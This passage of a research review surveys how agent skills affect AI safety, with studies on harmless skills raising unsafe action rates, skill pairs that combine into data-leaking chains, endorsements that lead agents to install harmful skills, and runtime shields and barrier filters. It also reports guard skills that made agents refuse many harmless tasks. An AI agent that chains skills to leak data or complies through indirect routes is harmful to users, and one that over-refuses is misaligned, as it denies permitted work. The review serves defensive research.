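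Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs, and their counts match Qwen3-30B's results. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe, so random variation is unlikely to explain the change. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

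In one example, an agent refused to microwave a mobile phone when its prompt contained no skills. With a harmless skill in the prompt, the agent put the phone in and turned on the microwave, even though it had recognised the danger.

### Which parts of a skill matter

Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions mainly when they fit the request. The average rate was 43.1% without skills and 53.4% with matched skills. It was 43.4% with random skills from the same library and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. Random skills did raise the rate by about 8 points on household tasks, perhaps because those tasks share many of the same steps.

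Zhang and colleagues then varied what Qwen3-30B read while keeping the choice of skills the same. These are its unsafe action rates:

| Text in the prompt | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Skill without its steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
| Raw record of the original run | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| Steps only | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Full skill | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |

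Removing the steps made the agent safer on all three benchmarks, while removing the description had mixed effects. The raw records led to fewer unsafe actions than the skills distilled from them. Distilling a run removes failed and repeated operations and replaces specific names and values with placeholders, but the experiment can't show which of these changes matters. It also doesn't report each version's accuracy, so the raw records may have been safer partly because they were less useful.

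Improving the skills led to even more unsafe actions. In a test on SafeAgentBench and AgentHarm, GPT-5.4-nano edited each model's skill library over 100 rounds and kept a revision only if it improved results on harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and the unsafe action rate rose by 4.9 points. Every final library led to more unsafe actions than its starting version. The selection rule did not include results on harmful requests, so it could not reject revisions that made those requests easier to carry out.

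### Less caution or more competence?

In these tests, a run counts as safe if the agent refuses or if it tries to help but can't work out how. Skills could therefore raise the unsafe action rate by making a willing agent more competent, without making it less cautious.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to agents that had collected experience only from harmless ones. Success on the harmful tasks rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17% to 23% on browser tasks and from 30% to 39% on household tasks.

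The researchers read the runs that had become unsafe to find the main cause of each. In Claude's household tasks, 39% of these runs became unsafe mainly because the stored experience corrected an output format that had previously stopped Claude from completing the task. On browser tasks, the figure was 9%. In the remaining runs, the experience supplied steps that were dangerous in the new setting, such as lighting something, or general routines such as "open, then place". Such steps can show the agent how to do a task as well as encourage it to act, so competence may explain more of the change than the formatting cases suggest.

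Refusal rates are a more direct measure of caution. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), after a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, its refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its success at carrying them out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

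GPT-4o's rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but was 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with longer system instructions that kept the prompt the same length. Adding examples of refusals to the stored experience reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless tasks.

The evidence that harmless skills weaken safety is strong for the models in these studies but less certain for the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues used small models, and the larger models in the other studies are now old. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. On LPS-Bench, one request changes the score by about 1.5 points, which is more than Nemotron's increase of 1.2. A language model judged the cases that fixed rules couldn't settle, though without being told which runs had used skills.

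Zhang and colleagues measured unsafe actions only on harmful requests, so their results show that skills can make an agent easier to misuse. The results don't show whether harmless skills cause accidents during ordinary work.

### Checking each action before it happens

Zhang and colleagues also tested a check between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, a language model reads the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed call. It doesn't see the skills. It either allows the call or blocks it, and a block ends the run. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, with accuracy followed by the unsafe action rate:

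| Setting | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 62.2 / 71.3 | 69.2 / 22.8 | 50.8 / 53.8 |
| Skills | 70.3 / 86.7 | 79.0 / 30.7 | 60.0 / 66.2 |
| No skills, with check | 62.2 / 38.7 | 58.8 / 6.9 | 50.8 / 16.9 |
| Skills, with check | 67.6 / 44.0 | 71.9 / 6.9 | 52.3 / 20.0 |

The check lowered the unsafe action rate of the agent with skills by 23.8 to 46.2 points. Accuracy fell by 2.7 to 7.7 points but stayed above that of the agent without skills. But on household tasks, 44% of runs on harmful requests still contained an unsafe action, and skills still added some risk on two of the three benchmarks.

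The check makes the system safer without making the agent more cautious, because the measure excludes actions the check blocks. In a separate test of enforced rules, Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes its own skills can also store mistakes. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a chance to build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second task, the same operation could be dangerous, for example because the archive contained a file designed to overwrite part of the system.

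On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The researchers don't give a comparable rate for agents that did the second task from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe behavior came from reuse.

In another example, an agent built a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The tool became unsafe when the agent later used it on medical records, where it failed to remove ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

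Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether doing harmful tasks can affect how agents later do harmless ones. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of writing skills, all on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through alternating blocks of harmful and harmless tasks, then did three new harmless tasks. Only its skill library carried over from one task to the next. For example, an agent might learn to set up a code repository in a way that sends private settings to an outside address, then do the same for a user who asks only for the standard setup.

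Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them for the final tasks in 19, and caused harm in those tasks in 15. The average rate of harm was 13.1%, but only 1.5% when the earlier tasks were all harmless. This suggests that harmless experience rarely leads to harm on harmless requests. But in another test of two combinations, the rate was already 16% before any harmful task, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% figure.

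Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later prove harmful. In tests with one agent and two skill-writing methods, it cut harm on the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to keep more useful steps had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion.

### Harmless requests with risky skills

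People also install skills that strangers wrote. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request. Plainly malicious skills made up 139 of them. The other 124, such as one that sends internal documents to an outside service, could be acceptable with the user's permission. Under the system prompt, agents were to put the user's goal before a skill's instructions.

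Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three models, the researchers ran the same tasks without the skill as a control:

| Model | Malicious skills: without | Malicious skills: with | Permission-dependent skills: without | Permission-dependent skills: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2.2% | 29.5% | 16.1% | 50.0% |
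| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% | 40.3% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 25.8% |

The skills made these agents less safe, although a control in SkillReact, a study of skills used together, gave the opposite result. The agents also took some unsafe actions without any skill, especially in tasks where permission mattered. Each test used a single risky skill, so the tests don't cover skills that are dangerous only in combination.

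Liu and colleagues then tested a guard skill meant to make agents more cautious. It described the kinds of risk in their benchmark, which probably gave it an advantage. When four models could choose whether to load it, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell by only 1 to 4 points, since an agent had to recognise a possible problem before it would load the guard. Loading the guard before the risky skill lowered the rate by 11 to 21 points. But with the guard always loaded, the agents also blocked or refused an average of 22.5% of tasks that used harmless skills, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 60% of them.

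## Can agent skills that each pass inspection form an unsafe set?

Two agent skills that are harmless separately can be risky together. Suppose one skill reads a user's files to sort expenses, and another sends messages over the internet. An agent with both skills could send the user's private files to someone else, which it couldn't do with either skill alone. If a policy forbids any agent to have both abilities, each skill passes inspection alone but the pair fails.

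### A theorem about safe sets

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes this situation with a simple model. A capability is something an agent can do, such as reading files. A rule lists capabilities that together produce a new one, and it fires only when the agent has all of them. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach by starting with A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, then A is safe when

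$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset$$

Spera's example of a travel agent shows how the closure grows:

| Round | New capabilities | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Start | understanding the request, reading the user's profile | |
| 1 | flight search, hotel search, visa check | the request |
| 2 | price comparison | the profile and both searches |
| 3 | flight booking | the price comparison and the visa check |

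Suppose a policy forbids the agent from booking flights. If the agent starts with only the request, it stops after round 1, because comparing prices requires the profile. If it starts with only the profile, no rule fires. Each starting capability is safe alone, but together they lead to a booking in three rounds.

Spera's theorem states that safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that A and B can both be safe when A ∪ B is not. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let u₁ be file access, u₂ network access and f a forbidden leak, with a rule that produces f from u₁ and u₂ together:

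$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

The rule must have more than one input. If every rule had only one input, any capability reachable from A ∪ B would be reachable from one starting capability in A or B, so combining the sets would make nothing new reachable.

In this model, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe, so the model can't represent a guard skill that blocks a dangerous step, or an agent that declines to use an ability it has. The theorem is about what an agent could do, which may differ from what it will do.

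### What was already known

Security researchers encountered the same problem in the 1980s. Noninterference requires that secret activity not affect what an ordinary user can observe. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts, McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy this requirement but violate it together when connected. He proposed replacing it with a stricter property called restrictiveness.

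Spera's rules are Horn clauses, which have the form "if all of these hold, then so does that", and logicians have studied them for decades. Spera acknowledges that the observation that safe sets can combine into an unsafe one is not new to mathematics, and presents the contribution as applying it to AI agents, along with methods for auditing them.

A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is equivalent to a simple part of Datalog, a rule language for databases. It concludes that any system with multi-input rules has safe parts that are unsafe together. This is slightly too strong, because a system has no such parts if its only multi-input rule produces something harmless.

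Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that checking components separately is not enough, though anyone can verify the three-capability proof.

The supporting data are less clear. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs contained a step that needed several capabilities at once, so multi-input rules seem to be common, but this doesn't show that dangerous ones are. A simpler planner attempted such a step before all its inputs were ready 38.2% of the time. The follow-up treats these errors as cases where two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden, which the original study didn't measure.

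### How hard is it to check a set?

Checking a given set of skills is fast. The software counts the missing inputs for each rule, lowers the count whenever the agent gains one of them, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of up to k inputs each, this takes on the order of n + mk steps, or about 16,000 for 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three inputs each.

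A designer may also want to know which combinations to forbid. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one of its capabilities makes it safe, and every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set. Spera states in both papers that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that the problem has no known fast general solution.

This appears to be a mistake, because the designer can already answer the question by running the fast test once on the whole set and once with each capability left out. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 runs. The designer doesn't need to try removing several at once, since taking capabilities away from a safe set can't make it unsafe.

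Listing every minimal unsafe set can take far longer because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires one skill from each of 20 pairs. Those 40 skills form 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, which is more than a million. An agent that only needs to know whether its own skills are safe together can run the fast test instead.

### How common are risky pairs?

The theorem doesn't show how often real skills combine badly. Researchers have looked for such combinations on ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, collected 26,502 of its skills up to March 2026. The platform labeled more than 30% of them suspicious or malicious, and many others lacked complete safety labels. A scanning tool flagged some skills, and a language model that helped produce the labels classified about a fifth of those as harmless, so inspection methods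 give conflicting results even for single skills.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built SkillReact to look for risky pairs of skills. They downloaded 1,520 ClawHub skills and used text patterns to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or starting other programs. They defined ten forbidden combinations of two or three capabilities. A skill counted as individually safe if it didn't have every capability in any one of these combinations.

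By this test, 651 skills were safe. They form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these (22.25%), the two skills together completed at least one forbidden combination. The combination of file reading and outbound network access appeared in 72% of those 47,075 pairs.

The raw figure is best treated as an upper limit, because the scanner is designed to err toward flagging too much. It responds to words in documentation as well as to code, so it can count a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handles credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, it agreed with the scanner about file reading barely more often than expected by chance. Even when the labels are right, there may be no plausible task in which the two skills would cause the harm together.

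However, it isn't an upper limit on every kind of risk, because ten combinations can't cover all dangers and the individual test had already excluded 869 skills, some probably by mistake.

Wang and colleagues audited 200 cases, 20 for each forbidden combination, to find out how many flags were real. Each case matched one pair with one combination, since a pair can complete several. Two language models gave verdicts, then a human auditor made the final decisions and upheld 39 flags. Weighted by how often each combination occurred, the share upheld was 18.2%, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

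Turning this into a share of pairs requires an assumption. If a pair's flags are usually all real or all false, the estimate is about 4% of pairs (18.2% of 22.25%), or roughly 8,600. If every real flag belonged to a different pair, the share would be 6.8%. If the real flags were concentrated in a few pairs, it could be below 4%. At 4%, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, of which 1.8 would be risky on average.

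The audit was small for such an important figure. File reading with network access made up 43% of all flags, and the auditor upheld only 2 of the 20 such cases. If the auditor had upheld 4, the overall rate would have risen to 22.5%. There was only one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts first and never overruled them in the 159 cases where the two models agreed.

### Do models act on the risk?

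Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use such a combination. They gave three Claude models the text of real skill pairs and asked them directly to download a program from an outside address and run it. The table shows which commands each model issued in nine trials:

| Model | Download and run | Download only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
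| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The same skills and the same request therefore led to three different outcomes, depending on the model.

A further test suggests that the skills did little to cause compliance. Wang and colleagues kept the request fixed and changed only the skills in the prompt, using six models from other companies. Compliance was highest with no skills, at 17 of 18 trials. It was 11 of 18 with the risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 or 12 of 18 with a single skill. These models replied in text and had no tools, and the test didn't include the Claude models, so it can't show whether the skills influenced Haiku.

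This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmless skills raise the rate of unsafe actions. Both can be true because the skills had different roles. Zhang and colleagues' skills matched the request and supplied useful steps. Wang and colleagues' skills, which handled things like notes and calendars, added nothing useful because models already know how to download and run a program. These skills may also have made the request look out of place, and compliance without them was already so high that it could hardly rise.

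The Claude tests are also limited as a study of combinations because the agents already had a command line, which can read files and reach the network without any skill. Adding up the capabilities of such an agent's skills therefore understates what it can do. The forbidden combination was available from the start, so the outcome depended on whether the model would use it.

### When one skill's output feeds another

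SkillReact's labels show which capabilities are present, but not whether anything passes between the skills. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, studied this with SCR-Bench, a set of simulated tasks that count a failure only if the agent changes something in the simulated environment. They write the risk of a path π from one skill to another as

$$r_\pi = a_\pi\, q_\pi$$

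where $a_\pi$ is the chance that the agent follows the path and $q_\pi$ is the chance of harm if it does. If an agent follows a path 40% of the time and causes harm in 80% of those cases, the risk is 32%.

The benchmark covers three mechanisms:

- In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a file or a device, and another skill acts on it.
- In trust transfer, a review skill endorses something, and the agent then installs a harmful skill.
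- In authorization confusion, one skill gives advice, and the agent treats it as permission.

The table gives the average percentage of harmful outcomes, along with the models that had the lowest and highest rates when skills were combined.

| Mechanism | Without the combination | With it | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 0–1.4 | 33.6 | 0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 91.5 (DeepSeek-V4) |
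| Trust transfer | 1.1 | 83.9 | 25.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100 (Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Authorization confusion | 15.7 | 34.0 | 7.3 (GPT-5.4) | 88.4 (Kimi-K2) |

In the capability-flow comparison, the near-zero harm rates for agents with one skill largely follow from the definition of harm. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent finds a target with one skill and acts on that same target with the other, which an agent with one skill can hardly do. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 1.3% of trials with both skills, slightly less than the 1.7% with only the skill that acts. Telling the models to use both skills raised the average harm rate only from 33.6% to 35.9%, so most of the models that connected the two skills did so without being told.

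Trust transfer had the largest effect. Four of the five models installed the harmful skill in at least 96.5% of trials after an endorsement. The average across all five was 83.89%, though the paper's introduction presents this figure as a level that most models exceeded. The study had no condition with a neutral or unrelated review, so it can't separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of having any review. It is also debatable whether the review skill was safe to begin with, because a favourable review of a harmful product is a bad review even if it does no damage until someone relies on it.

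The results for authorization confusion are the weakest evidence about combining skills. The 71.8% rise in risky approvals reported in the abstract is the relative increase from 15.7% to 27.0%, which came from adding related background to the task, with no second skill involved. Adding a skill that gave strong advice raised the rate to 34.0%, only 7 points more.

In a subset of 52 cases, Xie and colleagues also tried an advisory skill that gave plain findings without strong recommendations. The rate of risky approvals was 35.1% with related background and no advisory skill, 18.4% with plain findings, and 39.6% with strong advice. Passing information between skills therefore didn't always make agents less cautious, and the effect depended heavily on how the information was worded.

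### Tracing data through a chain of skills

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, applied the idea of data flow to real skills. Their system, KnotScryer, analysed 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. It works in four stages:

1. It summarises what each skill takes in, what it produces and what side effects it has.
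2. It links one skill's output to another's input if the data types fit, the agent can see the output, the agent can supply the input, and the skills' own files contain evidence for this.
3. It searches these links for paths that carry private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation. It drops a path if something along the way cleans the data or asks the user for permission.
4. It checks that data could travel the whole path, and a language model judges whether a plausible task would lead an agent along it.

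The third stage can represent protective steps, which Spera's model leaves out.

KnotScryer found 612 risky chains. Li and colleagues then ran simulated attacks on a closed network, using three agent programs with three models each. On average, agents carried a chain through to the forbidden operation within two attempts in 79.2% of cases. If the attempts were independent and every chain were equally likely to succeed, this would correspond to a success rate of about 54% per attempt.

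Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75% of these chains, although it refused every direct request in Wang and colleagues' nine-trial test. The tests differ in many ways, but Li and colleagues also observed that models' safety training works better when the danger is explicit than when it arises indirectly through a chain of skills. Refusing an obviously harmful request is therefore not good evidence that a model will stop a harmful sequence.

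Completion rates also depended on the agent program. GPT-5.5 completed 51% of the chains in OpenClaw and 97% in OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower overall rate to a gateway that handles some skill calls and to protections for certain network requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet completed more chains in OpenClaw (92%) than in OpenCode (68%).

Whether these chains all consist of safe skills depends on which scanner inspects them. Li and colleagues compared their results with those of a second scanner, made by Cisco, which rated every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one skill in 522 chains, and the other six had incomplete labels. Removing one skill is enough to break a chain, so stricter inspection of individual skills could have broken most of the chains. The study doesn't report how many of the 13,598 skills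 the Cisco scanner would have removed in total, which a marketplace would need to know before adopting it.

KnotScryer's results are precise but probably far from complete. Li and colleagues also tried simpler methods on 1,062 popular skills. One method matched risk labels, much as SkillReact does, and produced 829,462 candidate links. When they tested a random sample of 500 with the model GLM-5.1, the attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time. KnotScryer reported only 13 chains among the same skills, and each worked in at least one agent program.

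Scaling up the sample suggests that well over 100,000 of the simpler method's candidates would succeed in a typical test. The success rate varied widely between agent programs, but even the lowest rate, 1.6%, would mean about 13,000 successes. Many of these may be near-duplicates. Li and colleagues say that they can't measure what share of all risky chains KnotScryer finds, but this comparison suggests that the share is small. If KnotScryer finds no risky chains in a set of skills, that is therefore weak evidence that the set is safe.

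### Checking a set when someone installs a skill

At installation, SkillReact adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already installed and looks for any forbidden combination that the new skill would complete. It blocks the installation if the combination is critical and warns if it is less severe. A second mode shows which installed skills are responsible. On the full collection of 1,520 skills, either check takes less than a thousandth of a second.

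Checking every pair of skills is enough for SkillReact's ten combinations, because each three-capability combination contains a forbidden pair of capabilities. A policy that forbade three capabilities together but allowed any two would also require checking groups of three skills, and the 651 individually safe skills form about 46 million such groups. Checking the whole installed set at once avoids this, since the software only has to compile one list of capabilities.

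The check reports only new violations, so it becomes less useful over time. Suppose a user accepts a warning about combining file reading with network access. The installed set now contains that combination, so no later skill will trigger the warning, even if it creates a much more dangerous route for the same data. This would happen quickly, because the scanner found file reading in 46% of the 1,520 skills and outbound network access in 71%. The mode that lists responsible pairs would still show the new route, but only to someone who read the list.

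False alarms are the other difficulty. If only about one flag in five is real, users may learn to click through warnings. KnotScryer's stricter links would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real risks. An agent that installs skills for itself shouldn't base that decision on another skill's review, because endorsements strongly affected the models in SCR-Bench.

Separating skills may work better than warning about them. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting which files and network addresses each skill can reach, and asking the user before data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated one that uses the network. Li and colleagues propose hiding one skill of a risky pair while the other is in use. In their case study, an agent with two individually harmless skills leaked private data, but it refused to send the data when the researchers removed one of the skills. This is only one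 example, and hiding a skill helps only if the agent has no other way, such as a command line, to do the same thing.

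## Can a separate safety layer protect every combination of skills?

Blocking a risky pair of skills at installation works only if someone knows which pairs are risky. Engineers can instead leave the skills unchanged and add one safety layer that checks every action just before it happens, whichever skill produced it. Zhang and colleagues' check before each tool call works this way, but it relies on a language model's judgement, whereas safety layers for robots sometimes come with a proof of safety.

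### Always leaving a way out

A safety layer has to prevent states in which harm is unavoidable, as well as block actions that cause immediate harm. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 m away and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so it will crash whatever it does next.

The proof needs a set S of harmless states with one property: from every state in S, at least one allowed action is certain to lead to another state in S. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls such a set control invariant and calls the largest one the viability kernel. For the car, it contains every state in which the distance d to the wall is at least the stopping distance:

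$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

If the agent starts in S and the layer blocks every action that could lead out of S, the agent never leaves. This argument doesn't depend on the skills, so it holds whether someone blends them, chains them or merges their weights. The layer also differs from safety-constrained transfer, where a large enough reward can outweigh an added safety penalty.

The largest invariant set is often too hard to compute. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a substitute that accepts a command only if a backup manoeuvre could still bring the robot to a safe final state afterwards.

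### Shields built from a model and a rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe set in advance:

1. A designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic.
2. The designer adds a coarse model of what the environment can do.
3. Software treats the two as a game. The environment picks what happens, the agent picks actions, and the agent loses if it breaks the rule. The software finds every state from which the agent can avoid losing forever.
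4. At run time, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states, whatever the environment does.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, taking a level of 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, since three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres.

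A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Replacement suits old skills because it works with a fixed policy that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only when, according to the model, it could make a violation unavoidable.

Shields can also remember what has happened. In the earlier two-room example, a shield could block the second shortcut after the first bump.

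Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded agents broke no safety rules and usually learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. These agents learned single tasks, so the argument that shields protect recombined skills depends on the proof rather than the experiments.

### Safety critics reused on new tasks

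When nobody can write down a model, an agent can learn which actions are dangerous. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted chance of a future failure:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here I(s) is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable. On a new task, the critic removes any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε. Discounting can hide distant dangers because, with γ = 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away counts as only 0.12.

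An action's risk depends on what the agent does next. If the critic learned from the reckless behaviour of early training, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy it was already restricting.

They tested the critic on three harder versions of its training tasks:

- In a navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell in only 1% of the time while learning.
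- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot without the critic fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it performed worse than an unrestricted agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues also proved a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the critic is accurate and that its training data cover every state and action on the new task. Recombination easily breaks the second condition, as in the earlier example of rushing with a full cup.

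Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, reduced the dependence on what the agent does next. Their filter estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure if it tried its best from now on:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The margin ℓ is negative in a failure. The function f predicts the next state. A negative V means failure is unavoidable. Because the filter can take control itself, V doesn't depend on which skill acts next. Nakamura and colleagues learned f and ℓ from camera images, using 1,300 recorded attempts to handle an open bag of sweets.

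They then put the same filter over a human operator and two separately trained policies, which makes this one of the most direct tests of reuse. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

Later filters protect general-purpose robot policies or work on several robots. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to such a policy without retraining it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter for such policies among moving obstacles. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one filter for five tasks on four of five two-armed robots and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each robot in turn.

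| Filter | Collisions: without | Collisions: with | Task success: without | Task success: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% | 8.8% | – | higher |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, training robots | 64.1% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 23.7% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, new robot | 64.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% |

Every filter reduced collisions on average, but none came close to eliminating them. On one of the five new robots, Tabbara and colleagues' filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. These studies show that a filter can protect varied behaviour, but they don't test recombination because they didn't combine separately trained skills.

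### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single number h(x), which is zero or more in safe states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that h never fall too fast:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here u is the command, and α is a positive constant in the simplest version. The closer the system gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go further. The filter replaces the skill's command k(x) with the closest one that meets this condition:

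$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

For the car, h can be the distance to spare after stopping, d − v²/16. With α = 1, the condition requires braking of at least 8(1 − h/v) m/s². At 20 m/s, the minimum is:

| Distance to the obstacle | 45 m | 40 m | 30 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least braking allowed (m/s²) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

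If a skill outputs a command to coast at 40 m, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. If another skill outputs a command to brake at 3 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged.

### When two safety rules conflict

A safety layer's rules can also fail when they are combined. Suppose a second rule protects the vehicle behind by limiting braking to 4 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and an obstacle is 40 m ahead, stopping in time requires steady braking of 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s². The car can obey either rule alone but not both. At 4 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

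A filter may not detect the conflict in time. At 40 m, the barrier condition requires only 2 m/s², so braking at anywhere from 2 to 4 m/s² satisfies both rules for the moment. But even if the car immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the barrier condition will require more than that about 0.7 seconds later.

In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) studied this problem for groups of drones with limited acceleration. They calculated a margin that shows how close the rules are to becoming incompatible. In a demanding task with 20 different starting conditions, their controller acted on this margin before the standard filter ran out of permitted commands and completed the task.

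A designer can also compute the safe set for both rules together. If the car may never brake harder than 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must start braking earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues did the equivalent in one grid world by building a single shield from two rules. Running two separate shields in a row would be riskier, because the second could replace an action with one that the first would have blocked. But the designer has to repeat the joint calculation whenever a rule changes.

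### Contracts between skills

Computing one safe set for a whole robot, or a whole team, may be impractical. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the work by giving each component a contract. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$\langle A\rangle\; C\; \langle G\rangle$$

which means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. The handover condition for skills in sequence is a simple contract: the cup-carrying skill promises not to spill if it starts slowly enough. A fuller contract would also state that the floor must be dry and that no other skill may move the arm.

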